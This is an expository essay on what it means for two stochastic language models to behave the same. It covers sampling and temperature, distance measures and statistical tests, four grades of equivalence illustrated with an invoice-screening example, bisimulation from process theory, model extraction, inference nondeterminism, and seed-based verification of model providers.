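# Grades of Behavioral Equivalence Between Stochastic Generative Models

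## How a language model produces text, and what counts as its behavior

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece. The software around the model usually picks the next piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Statisticians call such a system a stochastic generative model, where "generative" means that it produces new material and "stochastic" means that chance is involved.

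Two such models are behaviorally equivalent if they "behave the same", which can mean several things. The models might print the same text letter for letter, have the same probabilities for every possible reply, give the same answers in different words, or make the same choices when the stakes are high. Each reading, stated precisely, is a grade of equivalence. The choice of grade matters most when a developer retires a model and presents a separately trained or retrained successor as its continuation, with the same character. Character here means a lasting pattern of dispositions to notice, value, choose and respond, shown across many kinds of situation. Whether the old and new models are the same entity is a separate question, because two distinct models can behave the same way, just as two coins can have the same bias.

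### From a context to probabilities

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* shows "ChatGPT is great!" split into six tokens and gives an average of about four characters per English token. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The context is all the text a model has received and produced so far. In a chat product, it can include the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and hidden instructions from the company. According to OpenAI's help page *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?*, even one extra space can change the output.

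Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example small enough to follow by hand. A customer-support system has the context "refund order please" and a vocabulary of only four tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. From the context the network computes one raw score per token, in this case 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called the softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities *p*:

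*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that someone outside the network chooses. At *T* = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, so looking up the order has probability 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same scores:

| Setting | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
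|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| *T* = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| *T* = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to this point nothing is random. The network computes the same scores whenever the context, the weights (the numbers that training has set inside the network) and the numerical conditions are the same.

### From probabilities to text

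Decoding picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. In the example, the model therefore looks up the order every time, at any temperature, because temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their ranking.

Sampling draws a token at random instead. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided so that each token has a piece as long as its probability. At *T* = 1, looking up the order occupies the piece from 0 to 0.637 and escalating occupies the piece from 0.637 to 0.839, so a dart that lands at 0.70 escalates the case. Lowering the temperature lengthens the longest piece, and raising it makes the pieces more equal. The probability of denying the request rises from 0.1% at *T* = 0.5 to about 8% at *T* = 2. Many decoders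 also remove the least likely tokens before drawing, keeping either a fixed number of candidates (top-k) or just enough of them to reach a set share of the probability (top-p).

The random number that selects each token comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed, applied to the same probabilities in the same order, gives the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small, older model, gives both the same seed and checks that their sampled texts match token for token. Fixing the seed therefore makes a draw repeatable but doesn't change the probabilities.

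The software appends each selected token to the context, and the network computes new scores for the next one. A different token early on changes the context for every token after it. If the support system escalates in one run and looks up the order in another, the two runs receive different information and may end with different decisions about the refund.

### Why a single output is not the behavior

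Suppose two people each run the support system once at *T* = 1. One sees it look up the order, and the other sees it escalate the case. They used the same model, but a single run can't show either of them its behavior, which includes escalating in about 20 percent of runs and denying the request in about 2 percent. Matching single outputs are also weak evidence that two systems behave the same way. If one copy runs once at *T* = 0.5 and another runs once at *T* = 2, there is about a 39 percent chance that both look up the order, although the second copy denies requests far more often than the first.

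The greedy output is no better as a summary. If the leading token had probability 0.637 at each of ten steps, a sampled text would match the greedy text in all ten places about once in ninety runs, and less often with each further token. Aboulalaâ makes the general point that a model supplies a whole distribution for a context, and a separate rule picks one word from it.

A model's behavior is a family of sampling distributions, one for each context. For a context *x*, the distribution *P*(*y* | *x*) gives the probability of each possible completion *y*, the text produced in reply. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in *y*, each computed with the earlier tokens already in the context. The family is too large to write out, and an outsider can only draw samples from it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations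 that are twenty tokens long.

Under this definition, models with different weights can behave identically, because different weights can define the same probabilities, as Aboulalaâ notes. The same weights can also produce different behavior, as in the table above, where every row comes from one set of scores. The output a user sees depends on the weights, the decoding settings and the serving software, and the user often cannot see the settings. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set a default temperature of 1.0 for developers who call their models from other programs, but do not disclose the settings inside their own chat products. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 for its web interface. With some recent models, developers no longer choose these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave temperature,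 top-p and top-k out of their requests.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs from a commercial service either. OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for a repeated seed, and returns a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company alters its configuration. Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match. Greedy decoding can also produce varying outputs in practice, because server load affects the arithmetic, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

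Watermarking is a harder case. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would serve equally well. Ordinarily an arbitrary random number determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it, which leaves a pattern across a long text. Anthropic says that readers cannot tell marked text from unmarked text, but that anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote a passage. So a marked and an unmarked copy of the model behave the same to a reader but differently to someone with the key.

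### Measuring and testing a difference

Total variation distance puts a number on how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time are 0.1 apart. In the support example, the settings *T* = 0.5 and *T* = 2 are about 0.42 apart, the difference between their probabilities of looking up the order (0.869 and 0.453). The distance also determines how well someone can guess which of two equally likely sources produced a single outcome. The best strategy is right with probability ½ + ½TV, which is 55 percent for the two coins, compared with 50 percent for a random guess.

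A tester usually can't obtain a real model's probabilities and has to work from samples. A statistical test is a rule, set in advance, for deciding from a sample whether to declare a difference. For example, a rule for testing a coin might be to toss it 100 times and call it unfair if it lands heads at least 60 times or at most 40 times.

A false alarm is a finding of a difference that does not exist. With a fair coin, this rule gives a false alarm about 6 percent of the time. A tester can make false alarms rarer by requiring a more lopsided count, but will then miss more biased coins.

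Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. The 100-toss rule has a power of about 54 percent against the coin with 60 percent heads, so it misses the difference nearly half the time. It reports a difference about 6 percent of the time for a coin with 51 percent heads, barely more often than for a fair one. When a test finds no difference, the coins may be alike, or there may have been too few tosses.

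Two samples from the same source can also differ. Two batches of 100 tosses of the same fair coin have the same number of heads only about once in eighteen tries. A test's noise floor is the difference it measures between two samples from the same model, and a difference between two models means little unless it exceeds that floor.

### Where the question of sameness comes up

Disputes about whether a model is "the same" have at least three sources. One is companies running somebody else's model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies sell access to copies they run on their own machines. To save money, a provider may compress the weights by storing them at lower precision, and keep the original name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared samples taken from 31 of these services in the summer of 2024 with samples from Meta's own weights.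 They found that 11 had a different output distribution. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be expected to flag only one or two services if all 31 matched Meta's weights, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. In trials on copies they had altered themselves, the test reached a median power of 77.4 percent with about ten samples per prompt. Its power was much lower against mild compression to 16-bit numbers, so a service that passed could still have been running a lightly compressed copy.

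In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described weeks of user complaints that the previous version, Opus 4.6, had quietly become worse under the same name. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that it could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Anthropic denied that any changes it had made were meant to redirect computing resources to other projects. This denial was about motive, so it leaves open whether the model's sampling distributions had changed. The director's complaint was about competence at demanding work, which a model can lose while most of its everyday replies stay the same. A model's wording can also change considerably without any loss of competence.

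Anthropic calls the move from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 "mostly drop-in" for programmers, and the same guide lists changes in behavior. For example, at higher effort settings the new model can start subordinate copies to review its own work, which the old one did not do on the same tasks. Nobody would expect the two models to produce identical text. If a developer also says that a successor has the same character, it must mean a similarity that persists through changes like these, and it should specify which changes would count against the claim.

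The provider's customer wants the original output distribution, the engineer wants a model as capable as before, and the developer claims only that two different systems are similar. No single test could settle all three disputes. Before anyone can test a claim of sameness, it must specify which differences in output count, over which contexts, and within what margin.

Which differences matter depends on what the output is for. Hydari and Iqbal separate variation in wording from variation in action. Two replies to a customer can be worded very differently and serve the customer equally well. But changing one word in a database query can change which customers it returns, for example by including those with pending accounts as well as those with active ones. A measure that counts changed words would rate the two replies as more different than the two queries, which is wrong for most purposes.

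A model's behavior is a family of output distributions, one for each context, so two models can match in some contexts and differ in others. Gao and colleagues had models continue short fragments of Wikipedia in five languages. A match in these trials is evidence that two models continue encyclopedia articles similarly, but it gives little evidence about how either would answer a frightened patient or what it would do with access to a bank account.

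The equivalence margin is the largest difference at which two systems still count as equivalent. Without one, a tester with enough samples will detect some difference, however trivial, between almost any two systems, and a tester with too few will find none. Someone who accepts a coin as fair if its chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 has a margin of 0.02. The tester has to choose the margin before tossing the coin, because a tester who chooses it afterwards can make any result fit.

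## Four grades of sameness and which implies which

Anyone who claims that two models behave the same treats some differences in output as irrelevant. We can specify which ones by sorting all possible completions into classes, counting completions in the same class as the same output, and comparing only the probability of each class. Distributional, paraphrase and decision equivalence all have this form and differ only in how they sort completions.

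Let *f* be the sorting rule, so that *f*(*y*) is the class of completion *y*. In a context *x*, the probability of a class *c* under model *P* is the sum over its members:

*P*(*c* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*), over all completions *y* with *f*(*y*) = *c*

Models *P* and *Q* are equivalent under *f* over a stated set of contexts if *P*(*c* | *x*) = *Q*(*c* | *x*) for every class *c* and every context *x* in the set.

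Distributional equivalence puts each completion in a class of its own, so even a changed comma counts as a difference. Paraphrase equivalence uses meaning classes, which are sets of completions that mean the same thing in a given context. The context matters because "yes" means one thing after "Shall I pay it?" and another after "Is it a forgery?" Decision equivalence has one class for each available choice, such as approving or refusing a payment, and covers only a stated set of consequential decisions.

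Greedy equivalence, which doesn't fit this form, holds between two models when greedy decoding produces identical text from both in every context considered. The models must have the same top token at each step of that text, but its probability can be 0.40 in one model and 0.90 in the other.

### Why sorting can only shrink a distance

Total variation distance is a maximum over events, and every event about classes is also an event about completions. "The model refuses", for instance, is the event that the model prints one of the completions that amount to a refusal. The reverse is not true, because "the model prints this particular refusal" is not an event about decisions. The distance between classes is therefore a maximum over fewer events, and it can't be larger. If *f*(*P*) stands for the probabilities that *P* gives to the classes, then:

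TV(*f*(*P*), *f*(*Q*)) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The distance shrinks when differences inside a class cancel out. For example, one model may use one wording of a message more often than the other model does and a second wording less often, yet convey the message equally often overall. Someone who sees only a model's decision can't identify the model more reliably than someone who reads the whole reply.

A difference between two models' decisions therefore proves that their sampling distributions differ by at least as much, but models whose decisions show no difference may still differ in wording. The kind of test that Gao and colleagues used has the same limit, because its kernel, a formula that scores how alike two completions are, determines which differences the test can detect.

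### Four models and an unsigned invoice

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen invoices, and one arrives without a signature. The model has four possible replies. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each reply as a single token. The table gives the probability of each reply for four models, A to D, followed by the sums for two larger classes of replies.

| Reply or class | A | B | C | D |
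|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, the signature is missing" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "I can't approve it unsigned" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "No, the supplier looks unreliable" | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| "Approved" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Any refusal over the signature | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Any refusal | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two replies about the signature form one meaning class. The reply about the supplier gives a different reason, so it belongs to another meaning class, but all three replies make the same decision. Compared with A, the other models come out as follows:

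| Compared with A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same greedy reply | Yes | No | No |
| Distance between completions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Distance between meaning classes | 0.35 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Distance between decisions | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

B matches A only under greedy decoding, where both models print "No, the signature is missing" every time. When the company samples from them, A approves about 300 of every 1,000 such invoices and B approves about 20.

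C matches A in meaning. It swaps the probabilities of the two replies about the signature, which makes the completion distributions differ by 0.20 and changes the greedy reply. But the two replies mean the same thing, so the total probability of that meaning stays the same.

D matches A only in the decision. It refuses just as often as A, but usually because of the supplier. Sorting replies by meaning leaves the distance at 0.45, because D uses both signature replies less often than A and the differences don't cancel. Sorting by decision reduces the distance to zero, because the extra 0.45 on the supplier reply offsets the 0.30 and 0.15 missing from the two signature replies.

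The model that looks like the worst copy of A also depends on the grade. B, the only model to pass the greedy test, looks worst when measured by completions or decisions, and D looks worst when measured by meaning.

### Which grades imply which

The example provides a counterexample for every implication that fails. Each row of the next table assumes a match at one grade and shows whether matches at the other grades follow.

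| A match at this grade | Distributional | Paraphrase | Decision | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | – | Follows | Follows, with a condition | Follows, with conditions |
| Paraphrase | Fails (C) | – | Follows, with a condition | Fails (C) |
| Decision | Fails (C, D) | Fails (D) | – | Fails (C, D) |
| Greedy | Fails (B) | Fails (B) | Fails (B) | – |

If two models match on smaller classes, they also match on any larger classes made up of whole smaller ones. Meaning classes are made up of whole completions, so distributional equivalence always implies paraphrase equivalence. Either one implies decision equivalence only if the match covers the contexts in which the decisions are made.

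The step from meaning to decisions also requires that a decision depend only on the reply's meaning, not its wording. Suppose a program pays an invoice whenever a reply contains the word "Approved". To a human reader, "That's fine to pay" means the same thing, but it doesn't trigger the payment. Two models whose replies match in meaning could therefore lead the program to pay different numbers of invoices. Distributional equivalence would rule this out if the same program reads both models' replies.

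Distributional equivalence implies greedy equivalence if the models divide text into tokens in the same way and no two tokens tie for the highest probability. In a tie, two programs may choose different tokens. To see why the division into tokens matters, suppose two models both print "No, unsigned" with probability 0.3, "No, unreliable" with 0.3 and "Approved" with 0.4. If one model begins both refusals with the token "No", that token has probability 0.6 and greedy decoding produces a refusal. If the other model has a single token for each whole reply, greedy decoding produces "Approved".

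Greedy equivalence implies none of the other three grades when users sample from the models. If a service always uses greedy decoding, its output distribution gives probability 1 to a single text, so greedy and distributional equivalence are the same for that service.

The four grades therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Distributional equivalence implies the other three, and paraphrase equivalence implies decision equivalence. Greedy equivalence neither implies nor is implied by paraphrase or decision equivalence. Even together, greedy and decision equivalence don't imply paraphrase equivalence. A model with probabilities 0.35, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.30 for the four invoice replies would match A both greedily and in its decisions, but it would refuse over the signature 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for A.

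A match at a coarse grade may also hold only at particular decoding settings. If the company lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, A still approves 30 percent of the unsigned invoices, but D's rate falls to about 22 percent. The lower temperature shifts D's probability toward its most likely reply, which is a refusal.

### How small differences add up

Exact equivalence is rare, so testers usually ask whether two models are close enough. A small distance at each token can become a large distance over a long text. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a limit for systems that move from state to state at random. A language model is such a system if each context counts as a state. If the next-token probabilities of two models are never more than ε apart in any context, the distance between their texts of *k* tokens is at most:

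1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

We can show this by running the two models side by side and arranging the random draws so that they pick the same token as often as possible. While the texts agree, both models have the same context, so each new token matches with probability at least 1 − ε. The texts are therefore identical after *k* tokens with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. The distance can't exceed the probability that the texts differ, so it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.001, this limit is about 0.10 for 100 tokens, 0.63 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 5,000.

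Bian and Abate also showed that some systems reach this limit exactly. Suppose one model has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of printing a word that another model never uses. After 1,000 tokens, about 63 percent of the first model's texts contain that word, and one appearance is enough to identify the model.

Other differences of the same size per token add up much more slowly. Suppose each token is a choice between two words. One model chooses each word 50% of the time, and the other chooses them 50.1% and 49.9% of the time. The distance per token is again 0.001, but over 1,000 tokens it reaches only about 0.025, because the second model uses the favored word one extra time on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 16.

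The limit also requires ε to hold at every token, and a small average difference can hide large exceptions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, often uses one program to generate text and another to update the model's weights, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes sequences in which the typical difference was around 0.001, but a single token had a probability above 0.4 in one program and as little as 0.01 in the other. The text after such a token also became unreliable, because the token was part of its context.

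*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) estimates the distance between vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models, over whole responses. In one set of runs, the distance was 0.541 over 500 tokens and 0.677 over 2,000. Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring conditions rather than from the difference between the programs. When SGLang scored its own 2,000-token responses again under a different server load, 52 percent of them contained a token that now had zero probability. The estimates also depend on the decoding settings. In runs of 500 tokens, the distance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 as the number of candidate tokens kept at each step rose from 5 to 100.

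For decisions, the limit depends on how many steps a model takes to decide. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) discusses a bound for processes that end in a visible success or failure. Their probabilities of success differ by at most ε times the average number of steps. If two models are within 0.01 of each other at every step and take 20 steps on average to approve or refuse an invoice, their approval rates can differ by at most 0.20. Spork and colleagues showed that some processes reach this bound too.

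Differences can also add up across successive versions of a model. Exact equivalence is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), but equivalence within a margin is not. Spork and colleagues give an example of a chain of states in which each state differs from its neighbor by 1/*n*, yet the two ends behave completely differently. Similarly, a developer could release ten successors to a model, each within 0.1 of its predecessor. If the original model never approved unsigned invoices, the tenth successor could approve all of them even though every release passed its test. A developer who claims continuity with the original model therefore has to test against the original.

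A similar problem arises when the classes themselves depend on approximate similarity. "I'd approve it" is close in meaning to "I'd probably approve it", which is close to "I might approve it", and a few more small steps lead to "I'd refuse it". A rule that puts every close pair in the same class would put approval and refusal together. Bian and Abate constructed a formal example of this, in which two states count as nearly equivalent but behave in opposite ways within two steps. Methods for finding meaning classes must therefore prevent such chains.

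### From single replies to conversations

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the context for the next turn. Users can respond differently to two replies with the same meaning, so models whose replies match in meaning on each turn taken separately may still produce different conversations.

Return to models A and C, which differ only in how they phrase a refusal over the signature. Suppose that "No, the signature is missing" prompts employees to sign the invoice and resubmit it 80 percent of the time. "I can't approve it unsigned" sounds more final, and only 30 percent resubmit. Suppose also that both models approve every invoice that comes back signed, and that nobody resubmits after a remark about the supplier. The total approval rates are then:

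A: 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.68

C: 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.58

The models match exactly in meaning at every turn, but their final approval rates are 0.10 apart. One could object that sentences with such different effects don't mean the same thing. That objection applies a stricter sorting rule, which groups two completions together only if they also lead to the same future.

Computer scientists developed such rules in the theory of processes, which studies machines that interact with their surroundings step by step. They picture an observer who tries to press buttons on a closed machine and notes which ones go down. Rob van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I* (2001) compares the field's many definitions of "same behavior" and finds fifteen that differ for a standard class of processes. One of the weakest, trace equivalence, compares only the possible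 sequences of presses. Suppose one machine always accepts button *a* and then button *b*, while another sometimes jams after *a*. Both allow the same sequences, so they are trace equivalent, but an observer who notices jams can tell them apart.

Bisimulation, the strictest of the common definitions, requires that each machine can match any move of the other and that the two are still equivalent afterward. *Reactive, Generative, and Stratified Models of Probabilistic Processes* (van Glabbeek, Smolka and colleagues, 1990) explains that Larsen and Skou extended it to machines that behave randomly. Two states are equivalent if, for every action and every class of equivalent states, they have the same total probability of moving into that class by that action. Paraphrase equivalence is defined by the same sum over a class, but bisimulation also requires members of a class to match in everything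 that follows.

If meaning classes satisfied this condition, including for the user's responses, a match on every turn would guarantee a match over the whole conversation. But few pairs of sentences have exactly the same effect on every later turn. Applying the condition strictly would split most meaning classes into single completions, which would turn paraphrase equivalence back into distributional equivalence. In practice, a tester who cares about conversations has to compare whole conversations.

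Some distinctions between the fifteen definitions disappear for a language model whose full text is visible. The visible text fixes the probabilities of what comes next, so two such models with the same distribution over whole texts also match at every step. The distinctions return when a model writes hidden reasoning before it replies. Suppose two assistants write "Let me check" and then approve or refuse with equal probability. One decides in its hidden text before writing "Let me check", and the other decides afterward. Their visible texts have the same distribution, but their hidden steps differ. Bian and Abate use a pair of states with this structure to show that equal traces don't imply bisimulation.

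An equivalence can also fail when a system becomes part of a larger one. Van Glabbeek and colleagues describe two schedulers that divide a computer's time between a maintenance program and two users. One scheduler picks among all three with equal probability. The other gives the maintenance program one third and splits the remaining two thirds equally between the users. The shares are identical until somebody locks out one user. The maintenance program's share then rises to one half under the first scheduler but stays at one third under the second.

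A content filter could separate models A and C in the same way. If it blocks the sentence "No, the signature is missing" and the software samples from the remaining replies, A approves 50 percent of the unsigned invoices and C approves 37.5 percent. The filter removes 0.40 of A's probability but only 0.20 of C's, so A's approvals become a larger share of the remaining probability.

### Grades of copying and the identity of a model

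Security researchers needed similar distinctions to describe how closely a thief can copy a model by sending it questions. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, studied classifiers, which give a probability to each of a fixed set of labels for an image or other input. They defined four goals:

- An exact copy has the same design and the same weights.
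- A functionally equivalent copy has the same output as the original for every possible input.
- A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on as many inputs as possible, given a stated distribution of inputs and a stated measure of agreement.
- A copy with high task accuracy gives as many correct answers as the original, or more.

Querying a model can't show whether a copy is exact, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In many networks, for example, a thief could double one unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output. Functional equivalence corresponds to distributional equivalence over all contexts, and it guarantees perfect fidelity however agreement is measured. Jagielski and colleagues measured fidelity by how often two classifiers gave the same top label, which is the classifier version of greedy equivalence.

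Task accuracy compares each model with the correct answers, not with the other model. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 percent of inputs may make their mistakes on different inputs and agree on only 80 percent. Equal benchmark scores likewise show that a new language model is as capable as its predecessor, but not that it behaves the same way.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that checking two networks for functional equivalence is NP-hard, even with access to both sets of weights, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses pairs of networks that differ only on inputs that solve a hard arithmetic puzzle, so finding a difference is as hard as solving the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary models may be easier to compare.

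Repeating the training doesn't guarantee functional equivalence either. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (cleverhans, 2020), a blog post about the same research, reports that two runs of one training procedure produced networks that were not functionally equivalent. Random starting weights, the random order of the data and small variations in the hardware's arithmetic all contributed. A developer who retrains a language model on the original data with the original method should therefore expect some differences in output.

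Glukhov (2026), in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, argues that anyone who calls two systems "the same model" must state which equivalence relation they mean and whether it concerns behavior, internal structure or the training process. Systems whose outputs match on tested inputs may still differ on others, and requiring identical weights is too strict, since many sets of weights define the same function. Glukhov's example is a compressed model, which may be the same as the original within a behavioral tolerance but different in structure.

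Glukhov is writing about identity, but the requirement applies equally to a developer who claims only that two distinct models share a character. The claim "the successor behaves like the original" could be true of both C and D or only of C, depending on whether the reasons for a refusal count.

Glukhov also argues that tests can refute functional equivalence but never establish it. With stochastic models, a single mismatch may be due to chance, so even refutation takes repeated samples. Tests can, however, support a weaker claim than equivalence in every context. If a tester draws contexts at random from a stated population and fixes a margin in advance, enough samples can show with high confidence that the average distance between two models' decisions is below that margin. The average can be small even if the models behave very differently in a few contexts, so a claim about rare, high-stakes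 situations requires tests in those situations.

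## Identical text under greedy decoding

Two models produce the same text under greedy decoding as long as they rank the same token first at every step, even if their scores differ. If no token's score differs by more than η between the models, they can pick different tokens only where one model's top two scores are within 2η of each other, because at worst the top score falls by η and the runner-up's rises by η.

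*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny disturbance swaps the two numbers, and greedy decoding prints "butter" instead of "eggs". The two distributions are only 0.001 apart, but "butter" is now part of the context, so even two perfect copies of a model can generate different recipes from there.

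Once the texts differ, comparing the rest word by word reveals little, because the models no longer have the same input. A tester can instead feed one model's text to the other and check, at each position, whether the second model's top token matches the text. A near-tie then causes one mismatch without affecting the rest of the comparison.

### Why a model can fail to match itself

Computers usually store the numbers in a network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines added eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

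Each score in a language model comes from long chains of such sums. Thinking Machines argues that the operations a language model uses to generate text normally have a fixed order. For this reason, it disputes that outputs vary mainly because a graphics chip's parallel cores add their results in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit.

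The order of addition changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and add up the partial results, which changes the last digits. Most serving software is not batch-invariant, meaning that its results depend on the batch size. Users can't see how many other people are sending requests, so the variation looks random to them, even though the server would repeat its outputs exactly if it received the same set of requests again.

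In 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two replies picked at random therefore had at most an 8 percent chance of matching.

All 80 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Those eight runs produced at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72.

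The company then rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order at any batch size. Long sums over earlier tokens were the hardest case. The new software splits them into pieces of 256 tokens, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always has three full pieces and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these changes, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

The fix made the model slower. In a separate test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving one operation reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60 percent longer than with the standard software. The company had put little effort into optimizing it. The fix also works only within a single setup, because a different chip or software version can still change the last digits of the computed values.

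Models vary widely in how often they give different replies to the same request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to small models, five times each under greedy decoding with standard software. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies all five times for 73.4 percent of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. Anyone counting identical texts to check whether two servers both run Qwen 2.5 7B should therefore expect many mismatches even if they do.

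### Sharing the random seed

Most users sample from a model instead of decoding greedily. A similar test works for sampled text if both models use the same random numbers. Many serving programs draw a token by adding noise to the scores and picking the highest total:

chosen token = the token *i* with the largest *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the token's raw score, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. With Gumbel noise, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. At *T* = 0 the noise disappears, which leaves greedy decoding.

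In the customer-support example, two independent runs at *T* = 1 choose the same action about 47 percent of the time. If the runs have identical scores and share a seed, which fixes all the noise, they always choose the same action.

Matching for every seed is stricter than distributional equivalence. It implies equal probabilities, because the same seeds produce each token in both models. But equal probabilities don't guarantee a match. One program might add Gumbel noise while another picks a random point on a line divided in proportion to the token probabilities, so the same seed could produce different tokens.

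Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, used a shared seed to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. In their method, Token-DiFR, a verifier with a trusted copy of the weights replays the provider's text. At each position, the verifier adds the seed's noise to the trusted copy's scores and computes:

divergence = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token)

The divergence is zero when the tokens match. Suppose the noise for the four support actions is 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.6. Adding this to the raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 gives totals of 2.7, 2.85, 0.7 and −0.4, so the trusted copy escalates the case. If the provider's model looked up the order instead, the divergence is 0.15, which a small numerical difference might explain. If it denied the request, the divergence is 3.25, which is much harder to explain that way. The method caps very large values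 so that a few outliers don't dominate the average.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. Over 98 percent of tokens matched when the provider ran the advertised model correctly, but the match rate often stayed above 95 percent with minor faults, so a verifier has to average the divergence over many tokens. When a provider had compressed the weights to 4-bit numbers, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish its output almost perfectly from that of a correctly run model. Subtler compression, applied only to the stored results that a model reuses for earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

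The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check needs no seed and measures how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model and then adjusted the temperature until this average matched the expected value. The simpler check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

Differences in hardware and software remain a problem. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest outputs from several setups of the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic score couldn't detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. One widely used software library, run honestly with that model, diverged from the reference about as much as the subtler compression did. The researchers leave users to decide whether such a difference is acceptable, which amounts to choosing an equivalence margin.

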